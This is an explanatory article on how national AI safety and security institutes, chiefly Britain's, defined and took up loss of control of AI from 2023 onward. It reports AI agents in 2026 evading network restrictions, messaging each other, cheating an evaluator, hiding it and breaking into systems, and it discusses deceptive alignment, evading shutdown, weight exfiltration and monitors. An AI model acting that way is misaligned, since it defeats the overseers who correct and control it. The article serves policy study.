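# Loss of control in the mandates of national AI safety and security institutes

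## National AI institutes and what they mean by loss of control

A national AI safety or security institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises officials on what it finds. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have since set up similar bodies. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Staff get access to models from the companies that build them, sometimes before release, then run experiments and publish some of the results.

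Few of these bodies can regulate. An institute that finds a dangerous model can warn the developer and its own government, but it cannot order anyone to withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation within the science department and has over 100 technical staff. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 noted that Britain has no AI statute, so the institute has none to enforce. The European Commission's AI Office is the main exception because it also oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

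| Country | Body and later names | Launched or announced | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute (AISI) from February 2025 | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| US | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) from autumn 2026 | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce |
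| EU | AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
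| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | A network of research organisations, with no single parent |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

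All of these except the Chinese association belong to one international network, along with Kenya. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members described themselves as "technical organisations" that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The network also admitted "government mandated offices", which is how Australia could join a year before it announced its own institute.

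In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government attributed the change of name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has since met in Seoul to work on shared testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

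### What counts as losing control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Official definitions roughly agree on this but differ on how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for the 30 countries that attended the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, uses a strict definition, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

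A newer definition is broader. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on loss of control. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the brief's definition: humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". If a system escaped its restrictions and engineers shut it down a week later, that week could count as loss of control under the UN definition, but not under the 2025 one, because there was a way to regain control. A government that wants to count incidents or set a threshold for emergency action has to choose between the two. The research organisation RAND made much the same point in a study for the British government. According to the House of Lords Library, the study's main recommendations include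 a clear, shared definition with criteria for detection.

The 2025 report also distinguishes passive from active loss of control, a distinction still in use. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions and stop exercising oversight, either because the system's reasoning is too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because they trust it so much that nobody tries. For example, a benefits office might let an AI system rule on claims. At first caseworkers read every decision, but the system is quick and nearly always right, so they start approving its rulings unread. After some years the staff who could judge a claim have left, and nobody can explain a refusal or run the office without the system, even though it never resisted human control. The concern draws on research into automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation. Competition makes the problem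 worse, because an organisation that keeps checking may fall behind one that doesn't.

In active loss of control, the system itself undermines oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. A real example comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July 2026, when AI agents (systems that plan and carry out many steps with little human input) got round network restrictions. Agents in supposedly isolated runs exchanged messages. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into some systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. People stopped the activity, and the panel treats the case as a warning about one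 possible route to loss of control.

Active loss of control can also be deliberate. The *International AI Safety Report* considers a person who instructs a capable system to resist all interference and ignore any later request to stop. The person might act out of malice, to protect the system, or because they believe, as some AI researchers do, that humanity should give way to superior machines. This case is hard to classify because a person's misuse of AI leads to a system that nobody can stop.

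Researchers have mostly studied active loss of control that nobody intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) keeps the passive and active categories but focuses on systems that seek power, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), by contrast, mainly argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, biased facial recognition can leave a police force with a less accurate understanding of the world than it had before, and a feed curated by AI can shape what its users believe. On this view, human control comes in degrees, and assessments should focus on what people can no longer do.

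The second view is harder for a testing institute to act on. Staff can check in a laboratory whether a model switches off a monitor, but they cannot learn from the model whether caseworkers in an office elsewhere have stopped reading. An institute built around model testing will therefore lean towards the active kind of loss of control, whichever kind its founding documents mention.

### The terms for the work

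Misuse and misalignment are two sources of harm from AI. Misuse means people use an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write malware. Misalignment means the system itself pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend.

Misalignment has fairly mundane causes, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes experiments on two of them. In one, developers trained a system to write summaries that people with little time rated highly. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and some contained invented quotations that the raters took for real. The developers had specified the wrong goal by rewarding approval instead of accuracy. In the other, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system still went to the old spot, because it had learned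 the wrong goal from correct feedback.

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that people could lose control of a system when its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its environment allows it to do so. In the panel's press release, he says that all three conditions came together in the summer of 2026 "in a real system, not a laboratory". These conditions are a useful way to sort the institutes' work.

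Alignment researchers try to shape an AI system's goals so that it does not attempt harmful actions. AI control starts from the assumption that alignment may have failed, and adds safeguards to the system's environment that are meant to prevent a misaligned system from causing harm. The House of Lords Library's account of the British institute describes one such safeguard, in which an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour and a human audits what it has flagged.

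A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* lists ten capabilities that researchers think could, in some combination, let a system undermine human control. They include deception, persuasion, self-replication and offensive hacking. No one knows which combination would be enough, and the answer would depend on the safeguards and on what the system could access.

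The risk of losing control depends on a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capability, because a system able to evade oversight may never do so. Propensity is harder to measure, since a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The report uses an example from animal training, in which a dog scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it only while its owner is at home. Seeing the dog jump once shows that it can, but finding out what it does when the owner is away requires a test the dog doesn't notice. The international network, under its new name, describes its shared work as measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI, and the announcement does not mention propensity.

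### How to read a mandate

A mandate, or remit, is what a body is officially told to do or says it will do. It is usually spread over several documents of very unequal weight. From the most binding to the least:

1. A statute or executive order. Officials must follow it until a legislature repeals it or a president revokes it, and its reach can be surprisingly long. Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), an explainer on the website of the US space agency NASA, now carries a notice that NASA is updating its communications under Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The British institute has nothing of this rank behind it. The government said in January 2025 that it intended to make the institute a statutory body, and a year later it had published no bill.
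2. A ministerial statement. It has no legal force of its own, but the minister controls the institute, so in practice staff follow it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, re-established the American institute under a new name in June 2025, as NIST records. A speech by an official outside the chain of command counts for much less. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said one would expect the AI Security Institute to be thinking about autonomous systems that may evade human control. That was an expectation, and the institute does not answer to MI5.
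3. A mission page. The institute's own staff can usually rewrite it without asking a legislature. The current American one, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, presents the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.
4. A research agenda. It records what researchers hope to work on, and they can drop an item when money or interest runs out.
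5. A job advertisement. It commits the institute to one hire at most. It is still good evidence of where the money is going at the moment.

An institute's founding order tends to be less specific than its job advertisements. The order may mention only "safety", while an advertisement for an engineer to build monitoring tools shows exactly what someone at the institute has in mind. Neither kind of document is much use alone for working out what an institute means by loss of control.

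A document can name a risk, imply it, omit it or exclude it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is on the Singapore institute's website, names loss of control in the heading "Loss-of-control risk assessment", one of five in its chapter on assessing risk. The AI Security Institute's home page only implies the risk. It doesn't use the phrase, but it lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions the institute works on, and research on control and alignment makes little sense unless someone thinks control could be lost.

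An institute that omits loss of control from its stated priorities may still do related work, and readers misread this category more often than any other. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the American institute: the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Loss of control is not on the list, but the institute later issued guidance on incident readiness and response in the training and evaluation of advanced systems. Similarly, a hacking test commissioned to study criminal misuse also measures one of the ten capabilities that could help a system undermine control.

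A topic is excluded from a mandate only if the wording explicitly excludes it. For example, the UN panel's reports are limited to AI "in the non-military domain", so they exclude autonomous weapons, however dangerous the panel's members think those weapons are.

### Four positions

The mandates can be grouped into roughly four positions. Britain treats loss of control as a core research subject, with separate teams for control and alignment. Since June 2025 the United States has told its institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The phrase doesn't exclude loss of control, but whoever raises it has to show that the risk is demonstrable. How hard that is depends on what counts as a demonstration. US agencies made some progress on that question in October 2026, when they adopted a term for agents that compromise their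 operators' controls.

Most other institutes, including those in Japan and Canada, treat loss of control as one hazard among many and give it a share of a small budget. China's official documents instead treat it as a matter of both state governance and national development, and the association that represents the country abroad has both "safety" and "development" in its name.

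## How the UK government took up loss of control in 2023

The British institute grew out of a scheme to get more AI into the economy. On 24 April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own capability in them and to use them widely, starting with pilots in public services within six months. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mentions safety often, mostly as a condition for people and businesses to trust the technology, but doesn't mention losing control of AI. By 2 November the same body had become the AI Safety Institute, and loss of control was one of its four evaluation priorities.

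### From adoption to frontier risk

The emphasis began to shift toward safety in June, when ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international summit that Britain would host that year. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models, but it had almost nobody to use that access. When Hogarth arrived, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience.

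On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it published its first progress report the same day (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The report, written by Hogarth, doesn't use the phrase "loss of control", and its two examples of risks that could grow with capability, cybersecurity and biosecurity, suggest a focus on misuse. But several of the people he had brought in had worked on little besides loss of control. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, as well as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, was helping to plan the research programme. One of the first partners was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication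 and adaptation", meaning the ability to copy themselves, keep running and adjust without human help.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) first used the phrase "loss of human control" in its second progress report, of 30 October. It was one of four areas of risk that the Taskforce's researchers would demonstrate at the summit, along with misuse, societal harm and unpredictable progress. The report also announced a partnership on loss of control with Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The programme was still broad, as the two recruits the report singled out show. Jade Leung had worked on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury was an expert in evaluating the social harms of existing models.

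### The two risk papers of October 2023

Between the two progress reports, the government published a three-part analysis of AI risk for the summit, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one part drew on intelligence assessments and covered only the period to 2025. The other two dealt with loss of control. Both carry a notice that they are not government policy, but much of their vocabulary reappeared in the institute's remit a week later.

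*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the UK government's science department, sorts the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It describes two factors that could lead to loss of control, though it doesn't define the term in a single sentence. The first is that people hand over important decisions to AI systems, and the second is that AI systems act to reduce human control. These match the passive and active kinds of loss of control in the later *International AI Safety Report*. The first factor makes the second easier, since a system that already runs a lot has less control left to gain.

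The argument for the first route begins with organisations that were already using recommendation algorithms that spread extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients. They kept using these systems because the systems were cheaper than people or at least as effective. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, the cost of putting people back in charge rises, and eventually it may be hard to reverse course even if many people see the problem. The department compared this to climate change.

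The second route requires a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person, such as a terrorist who tells a system to preserve itself at all costs, or from a goal that nobody intended. The reasoning is that many goals are easier to reach with less human interference, so a system that consistently pursued one of them might work to reduce human control without being told to.

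The department found early signs of the capabilities, which it grouped under manipulation, hacking and autonomous replication. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that expressed opinions on it, and afterwards they agreed with the model considerably more often. No system could yet replicate and adapt on its own, though AI agents had managed some of the tasks involved. This evidence was thin and concerned only capability. The online study shows that a model can shift people's opinions, but not whether a model would do so to escape supervision. As evidence of the disposition, the department had laboratory examples of systems pursuing unintended goals and an argument about where such goals might lead. A catastrophe would also require the AI to have or gain some control over something like military or financial systems.

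The department gave no estimate of its own for how likely loss of control was. It recorded that many experts thought the risk very low, while many others thought loss of control was a real possibility and might be permanent and catastrophic. Those who thought it likely disagreed about when it would happen. Some researchers doubted that anyone could assess such hypothetical scenarios, while others considered loss of control the default outcome of the way AI was developing. The paper calls the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Not all readers took in this hedging. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the start-up Aligned AI, attributed to the government "the bold claim that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity".

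The other paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), uses a narrower definition of loss of control than the discussion paper. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts for it. Loss of control is one of its eight categories of future risk, and covers cases where people lose control and oversight of an autonomous model, which then takes harmful actions. Overreliance on systems that nobody can later remove is a separate category. A benefits office whose staff had stopped reading the AI's rulings would therefore count as loss of control only under the discussion paper's definition.

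Overreliance does return as one of three pathways to catastrophe. The other two are misalignment, in which a self-improving system pursues its goal against human interests and avoids being switched off, and a "single point of failure", in which one company gets so far ahead that its model comes to run several critical systems, which then fail in ways nobody expected. The experts also named five capabilities that would make an existential threat more likely:

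- agency and autonomy;
- evading shutdown or oversight, including by self-replication;
- cooperating with other highly capable AI systems;
- situational awareness, which might lead a model to behave differently in training and in use;
- self-improvement.

They disagreed about whether these abilities could emerge on their own or only if someone designed them. This matters for policy because it is easier for a government to ban designing these abilities than to stop them from emerging by accident. They also disagreed about whether engineers would be able to build a reliable off switch.

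The overall judgement was that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts considered it very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. This is a weak claim, because it takes very little evidence to support. The conditions for such a threat were also demanding, as a system would have to outpace the safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off, all at the same time.

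The paper's experts broadly agreed on which characteristics were the riskiest, but there was no agreed way to measure them, which could be a problem. In one of the paper's five scenarios for 2030, a company releases a system that it calls artificial general intelligence. The system passes all the agreed checks, but the evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe or has recognised the test and is hiding something.

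### Why ministers included the risk

Sunak (2023) made the political case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the 26 October speech that announced the institute. He said humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had to take the possibility seriously, because the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about it.

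Sunak then argued that the state should test AI models because only the companies were doing so, they didn't always understand what their models might become capable of, and competition pushed them to move quickly. Governments also had knowledge that companies lacked. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that tests touching on national security could create legal problems for private firms. Sunak ruled out rushing to regulate because, he said, nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

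The case for testing holds up reasonably well even if the risk is small, because the burden of testing is small compared with the harm in question and the results may show there is nothing to worry about. The appeal to the developers' warnings is weaker, because a warning that a model might escape human control is also a claim about how powerful it is. The Government Office for Science had pointed out the day before that AI companies attract investment partly through the perceived power of their models, and that this was highly likely to influence what they said.

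### Loss of control in the founding remit

Donelan presented the founding document to Parliament in November. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the mission is to "minimise surprise", for Britain and for humanity as a whole, when AI progresses quickly and in ways nobody foresaw. That wording left room for an improbable risk without committing anyone to a view of how probable it was. The institute had three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research and exchanging information with governments, companies and researchers. Its early evaluations would probably cover four areas, in this order:

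1. **Dual-use capabilities.** Could a model help malicious people with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, disinformation or getting hold of weapons?
2. **Societal impacts.** These included psychological effects, privacy, bias, discrimination and damage to democracy, with some of the testing after a model's release.
3. **System safety and security.** Staff would attack the safeguards on AI systems to find their limits, and research ways to improve them.
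4. **Loss of control.** Staff would test whether a model could deceive its operators, replicate autonomously or adapt to human attempts to intervene. They might also track how far AI could help to build more powerful AI.

Loss of control is the last of the document's four areas, though nothing in the document indicates that the order is a ranking. The document defines it as the risk that the people overseeing a system can no longer keep its behaviour within limits, perhaps because capabilities emerge unexpectedly and safeguards fail. This definition covers only active loss of control. None of the four areas includes the gradual handing over of decisions to AI, which came first in the science department's account, although it would have fitted naturally under societal impacts.

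The document is also inconsistent about propensity. Its main text includes a commitment to evaluate "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, but its list of priorities mentions only abilities. It describes testing for loss of control but does not yet set out a programme to prevent it. Its examples of safety research include tools for finding bias in training data, better evaluation methods and ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create, but none concerns alignment or AI control.

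The UK government's launch announcement of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, sets out a remit covering everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of humanity losing control of AI completely. Its description of loss of control comes almost word for word from Sunak's speech, and is firmer than the evidence behind it. The discussion paper had reported that experts were split, but ministers agreed with the sceptics that loss of control was unlikely while also adopting the more worried experts' view of how severe it would be.

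The government funded the institute's work. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told a House of Lords committee that the institute would get about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or about £400 million in total, if it could show that it was still adding value (Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

The same hearing also covered the Central AI Risk Function, a less visible body that the government set up that autumn inside the science department. It looks out for emerging risks and advises the regulators who already oversee AI in their own sectors. Camrose said that it focused on today's technology. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the department's deputy director for AI regulation, said that it considered all AI risks, including those that depend on how widely people adopt the technology and how vulnerable society is. Its stated remit therefore suited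 the passive kind of loss of control better than the institute's did. Greenhalgh could not tell the committee the function's budget.

The function is also responsible for the government's AI risk register. In 2024 the department told Parliament that it would start publishing the register that spring, according to an answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. The register now includes loss-of-control scenarios, as Jarvis (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question.

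### The objection about present harms

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) lists trade unions, human rights groups and academics among the signatories. In the passage that UNI Global Union quotes, the signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that for millions of people the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now".

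The government's own scientists agreed with part of this. They wrote in the Government Office for Science paper that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that work on today's harms would probably help prepare for later ones.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, replied to the general criticism when he appeared before MPs on 8 November. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks, because much more powerful models were due within a year. He also said he counted unacceptable bias in an AI system as a safety risk, and that the summit had held sessions on both societal harm and catastrophe. The discussion paper offers some support for treating these together. In it, the department described bias as a kind of alignment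 problem, because a model that discriminates is behaving in a way its developers did not intend.

Clifford's reply described the remit fairly, since the institute listed societal impacts second and loss of control fourth. It was less convincing about where the government's attention lay. Camrose conceded to the Lords committee that the government had shifted its emphasis towards safety since its AI white paper in March, which had stressed innovation. When the Bishop of Leeds asked him whether the new institute had any ethicists, he didn't know. An official pointed to the planned work on societal harms and to Chowdhury's involvement. Clifford's reply also largely failed to address the signatories' complaint about corporate influence, and the institute would depend on the companies concerned for access to the models it tested.

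## Why the UK institute kept loss of control after its 2025 renaming

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute narrowed its remit by dropping bias, but loss of control had a larger place in its stated remit by May 2025 than in 2023, even though the new name suggested a focus on criminals and hostile states.

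### From the press release to the research agenda

The UK government's press release for the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives examples of the risks the institute would now concentrate on. All are misuse of AI: developing chemical and biological weapons, carrying out cyber-attacks, and committing crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The one new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the press release doesn't mention loss of control.

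The announcement said that the institute "will not focus on" bias or freedom of speech. It did not mention loss of control, but the institute could still work on it, because its remit was to study "the most serious risks posed by the technology", and Kyle said that its work "won't change".

Ten days later, Kyle went further in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament (Kyle, 2025). He repeated the examples of misuse, then cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility that risks would come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country must not ignore them, and that the institute would be "critical to this mission". The same day, he sent a letter with much the same passage to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, but presented it there as a matter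 of preparing for future as well as current security risks (Kyle, 2025). Neither text contains the phrase "loss of control", though it is hard to see what else he could have meant. Kyle didn't explain why the press release left the point out, but the reason may be its audience, since people at a security conference expect to hear about attackers.

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published on 11 March, lists "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" among the risks for which protective measures were falling behind. The post also advertised jobs in a Safeguards Analysis team "to counter misuse" and in Control and Alignment teams "to counter loss of control".

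The post also explains why loss of control needed teams of its own:

- Safeguards against misuse are there to stop a human user, and their designers did not build them to withstand a model that is deliberately trying to get round them. The Control team works on measures that would.
- Those measures don't reliably keep working as models improve, because at some point the human auditors can no longer cope. The Alignment team works on systems that would not need to be held back in this way.

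This extended the institute's remit, because the founding document of 2023 had described tests for loss of control but no programme to prevent it. In August 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's list of its posts, staff were already planning research on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), with a focus on "loss of control and autonomy".

The AI Security Institute then published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May. It has six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Loss of control falls under "autonomous systems", which the agenda defines as risks from "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control" or from systems "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight".

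This is an odd definition. The first half begins with a person's misuse, which may be a way of fitting the subject to the new name. The second half is very broad, since a system that has resisted no one can still act without meaningful oversight if nobody is watching it. The domain's detailed programme is much closer to the usual idea of active loss of control. Its staff were to study whether models can subvert the measures meant to contain them, and how inclined models are to do things like "attempting to permanently circumvent human control". The founding document was inconsistent about whether to test models' tendencies as well as their abilities, and the agenda included both.

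A day later, the AI Security Institute's Alignment team published its own definition in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*. It covers systems that are autonomously pursuing a course of action that could cause "egregious harm" and that are "not under human control". This is clearer than the agenda's wording and leaves out misuse entirely.

The agenda has two teams for preventing loss of control. The Control team seeks safeguards that remain sufficient as AI approaches or passes human-level general intelligence. It works mainly on AI systems used inside the companies that build them, where a model may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. The Alignment team aims to ensure that AI systems stay honest all the way to superintelligence. techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, listed alignment and control as one of the agenda's three priorities in its summary for members.

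### The case for giving the risk to a security body

Security services normally deal with adversaries, and a misaligned model is not obviously one. Kyle avoided this difficulty by focusing on what could be damaged. He argued that once AI is used in the economy and critical infrastructure, a serious failure there threatens the country whether or not a hostile person caused it.

None of the AI Security Institute's criteria for choosing risks requires an attacker. The institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and that a government research body is well placed to develop solutions for. Loss of control meets the first two criteria almost by definition, if it can happen at all. The third is more debatable because AI companies know their own models best, though they also have commercial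 reasons not to examine them too closely.

It would also be wasteful to have separate institutes study loss of control and misuse by people, because the work overlaps. The Control team planned to adapt methods that organisations already use against human threats. The agenda also proposes working with the institute's cyber specialists to test whether a model could break into a developer's network and copy out model weights (the learned numbers that make a model what it is). A model that can do this is useful to a thief and could also use the ability to escape.

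Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, made the argument to a wider public in October 2025. Most of his speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), covered terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He turned last to the possibility that autonomous AI systems might one day escape human oversight and control. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and was on the whole an optimist about technology. But he also said that although AI "may never 'mean' us harm", it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He was treating AI as a potential threat even without hostile intent, which is a considerable step for the head of a service whose daily work is assessing people's intentions.

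McCallum gave no cases or figures on AI evading control, and said only that organisations like his should be thinking about it. He did give figures for other threats, reporting that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage terrorist plots since the start of 2020 and that the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35% in a year. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had "begun work" on rogue AI, which is a fair reading of his closing "We're on the case" but makes the effort sound more concrete than he did. The case for including loss of control was still precautionary. A few months later, the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control.

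In December an MP used McCallum's phrase about autonomous systems to ask the government for its view on mitigating such risks. Kanishka Narayan, then the minister for AI and online safety, told Parliament on 17 December that unintended behaviour by models could lead to loss of control, and that many experts took the possibility seriously. He said the institute's research priorities included tracking capabilities that could contribute to "AI's ability to evade human control", and mentioned the Alignment Project, the institute's fund for outside research. His answer matched what the institute's researchers had written in March. The next day the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which has one chapter on loss of control and another on societal impacts.

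### What was cut, and what the critics got right

The UK institute kept loss of control on its agenda after the 2025 renaming, as a comparison with its 2023 priorities shows. The best-known claim that Britain had dropped safety appeared in Fortune magazine on the day of the announcement. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". This was a reasonable reading of the press release, and Meyer hedged it and put the question to Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, but it was wrong about the institute's work on loss of control and only partly right about its work on societal risks.

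| Priority in November 2023 | Place in the May 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
| Help for malicious people with hacking, weapons and crime | Kept and enlarged, with a separate domain for criminal misuse |
| Psychological effects and manipulation | Kept under human influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Cut |
| Weaknesses in models' safeguards | Kept under safeguards analysis |
| Tests of models' ability to escape control | Kept under autonomous systems, with propensity added |
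| Prevention of loss of control (no programme in 2023) | Added, with Control and Alignment teams |
| Overreliance on AI (not listed in 2023) | Added under societal resilience |

The last row matters for passive loss of control, which the founding document had left out. The agenda includes "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" among the large-scale risks that the societal resilience researchers would model using interviews, case studies and data on how organisations use AI. These methods can pick up what tests of models miss. But the agenda calls this a new activity and doesn't describe it as work on loss of control. In the human influence domain, by contrast, researchers had built a game in which an AI player tries to deceive a human one, and they described the behaviours it measures as "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control".

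Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This was untrue of the remit, which included bias and discrimination under the second of its four areas, but closer to the truth about the work. The first test results the institute published, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents and safeguards, and its list of posts from before the renaming contains no study of bias. However, as Meyer pointed out, the institute had invited grant applications on societal questions.

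The criticism about bias is stronger than the one about runaway AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to regard bias and discrimination as a priority, and that it was unclear who would deal with them. Kyle answered that his department handled these problems elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. He didn't say that either would involve testing frontier models before release, and the ability to do that was the institute's particular advantage. The division is also somewhat artificial, because in 2023 the same department had described bias as a kind of alignment problem. By 2025, whether the institute would study an unintended behaviour depended on how severe the harm was.

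Meyer also suggested that Britain was falling into line with the Trump administration, which is plausible in part. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the assurance about freedom of speech is otherwise puzzling, since free speech had not been one of the institute's four areas. But a wish to please Washington would hardly explain why the institute kept loss of control, because JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the same summit that he was not there "to talk about AI safety". If ministers were following the Americans, they adopted some of their vocabulary but left most of the institute's research unchanged.

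The AI Now Institute is an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models have security weaknesses of their own and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. She feared that "under the banner of security" officials would scrutinise the models superficially and approve them too early. She thought proper evaluation had to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

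The documents give little support to the first part of this. Kyle described the defence laboratory's role as helping to assess what advanced AI can do in dual-use science, and gave the institute no part in clearing models for military use. The point about independence is much stronger. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies, and the press release on the renaming also announced a deal between the government and Anthropic to use AI in public services. A different unit made that deal, but ministers were presenting one company as both a supplier and a subject of testing. The agenda calls the institute an "independent technical partner to labs" without explaining what protects its independence. Loss-of-control research increases the institute's dependence on the companies, because the Control team is mainly interested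 in systems running inside them. The institute also withholds some of its methods as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't fully check whether its scrutiny is superficial.

### New wording and new tasks in 2026

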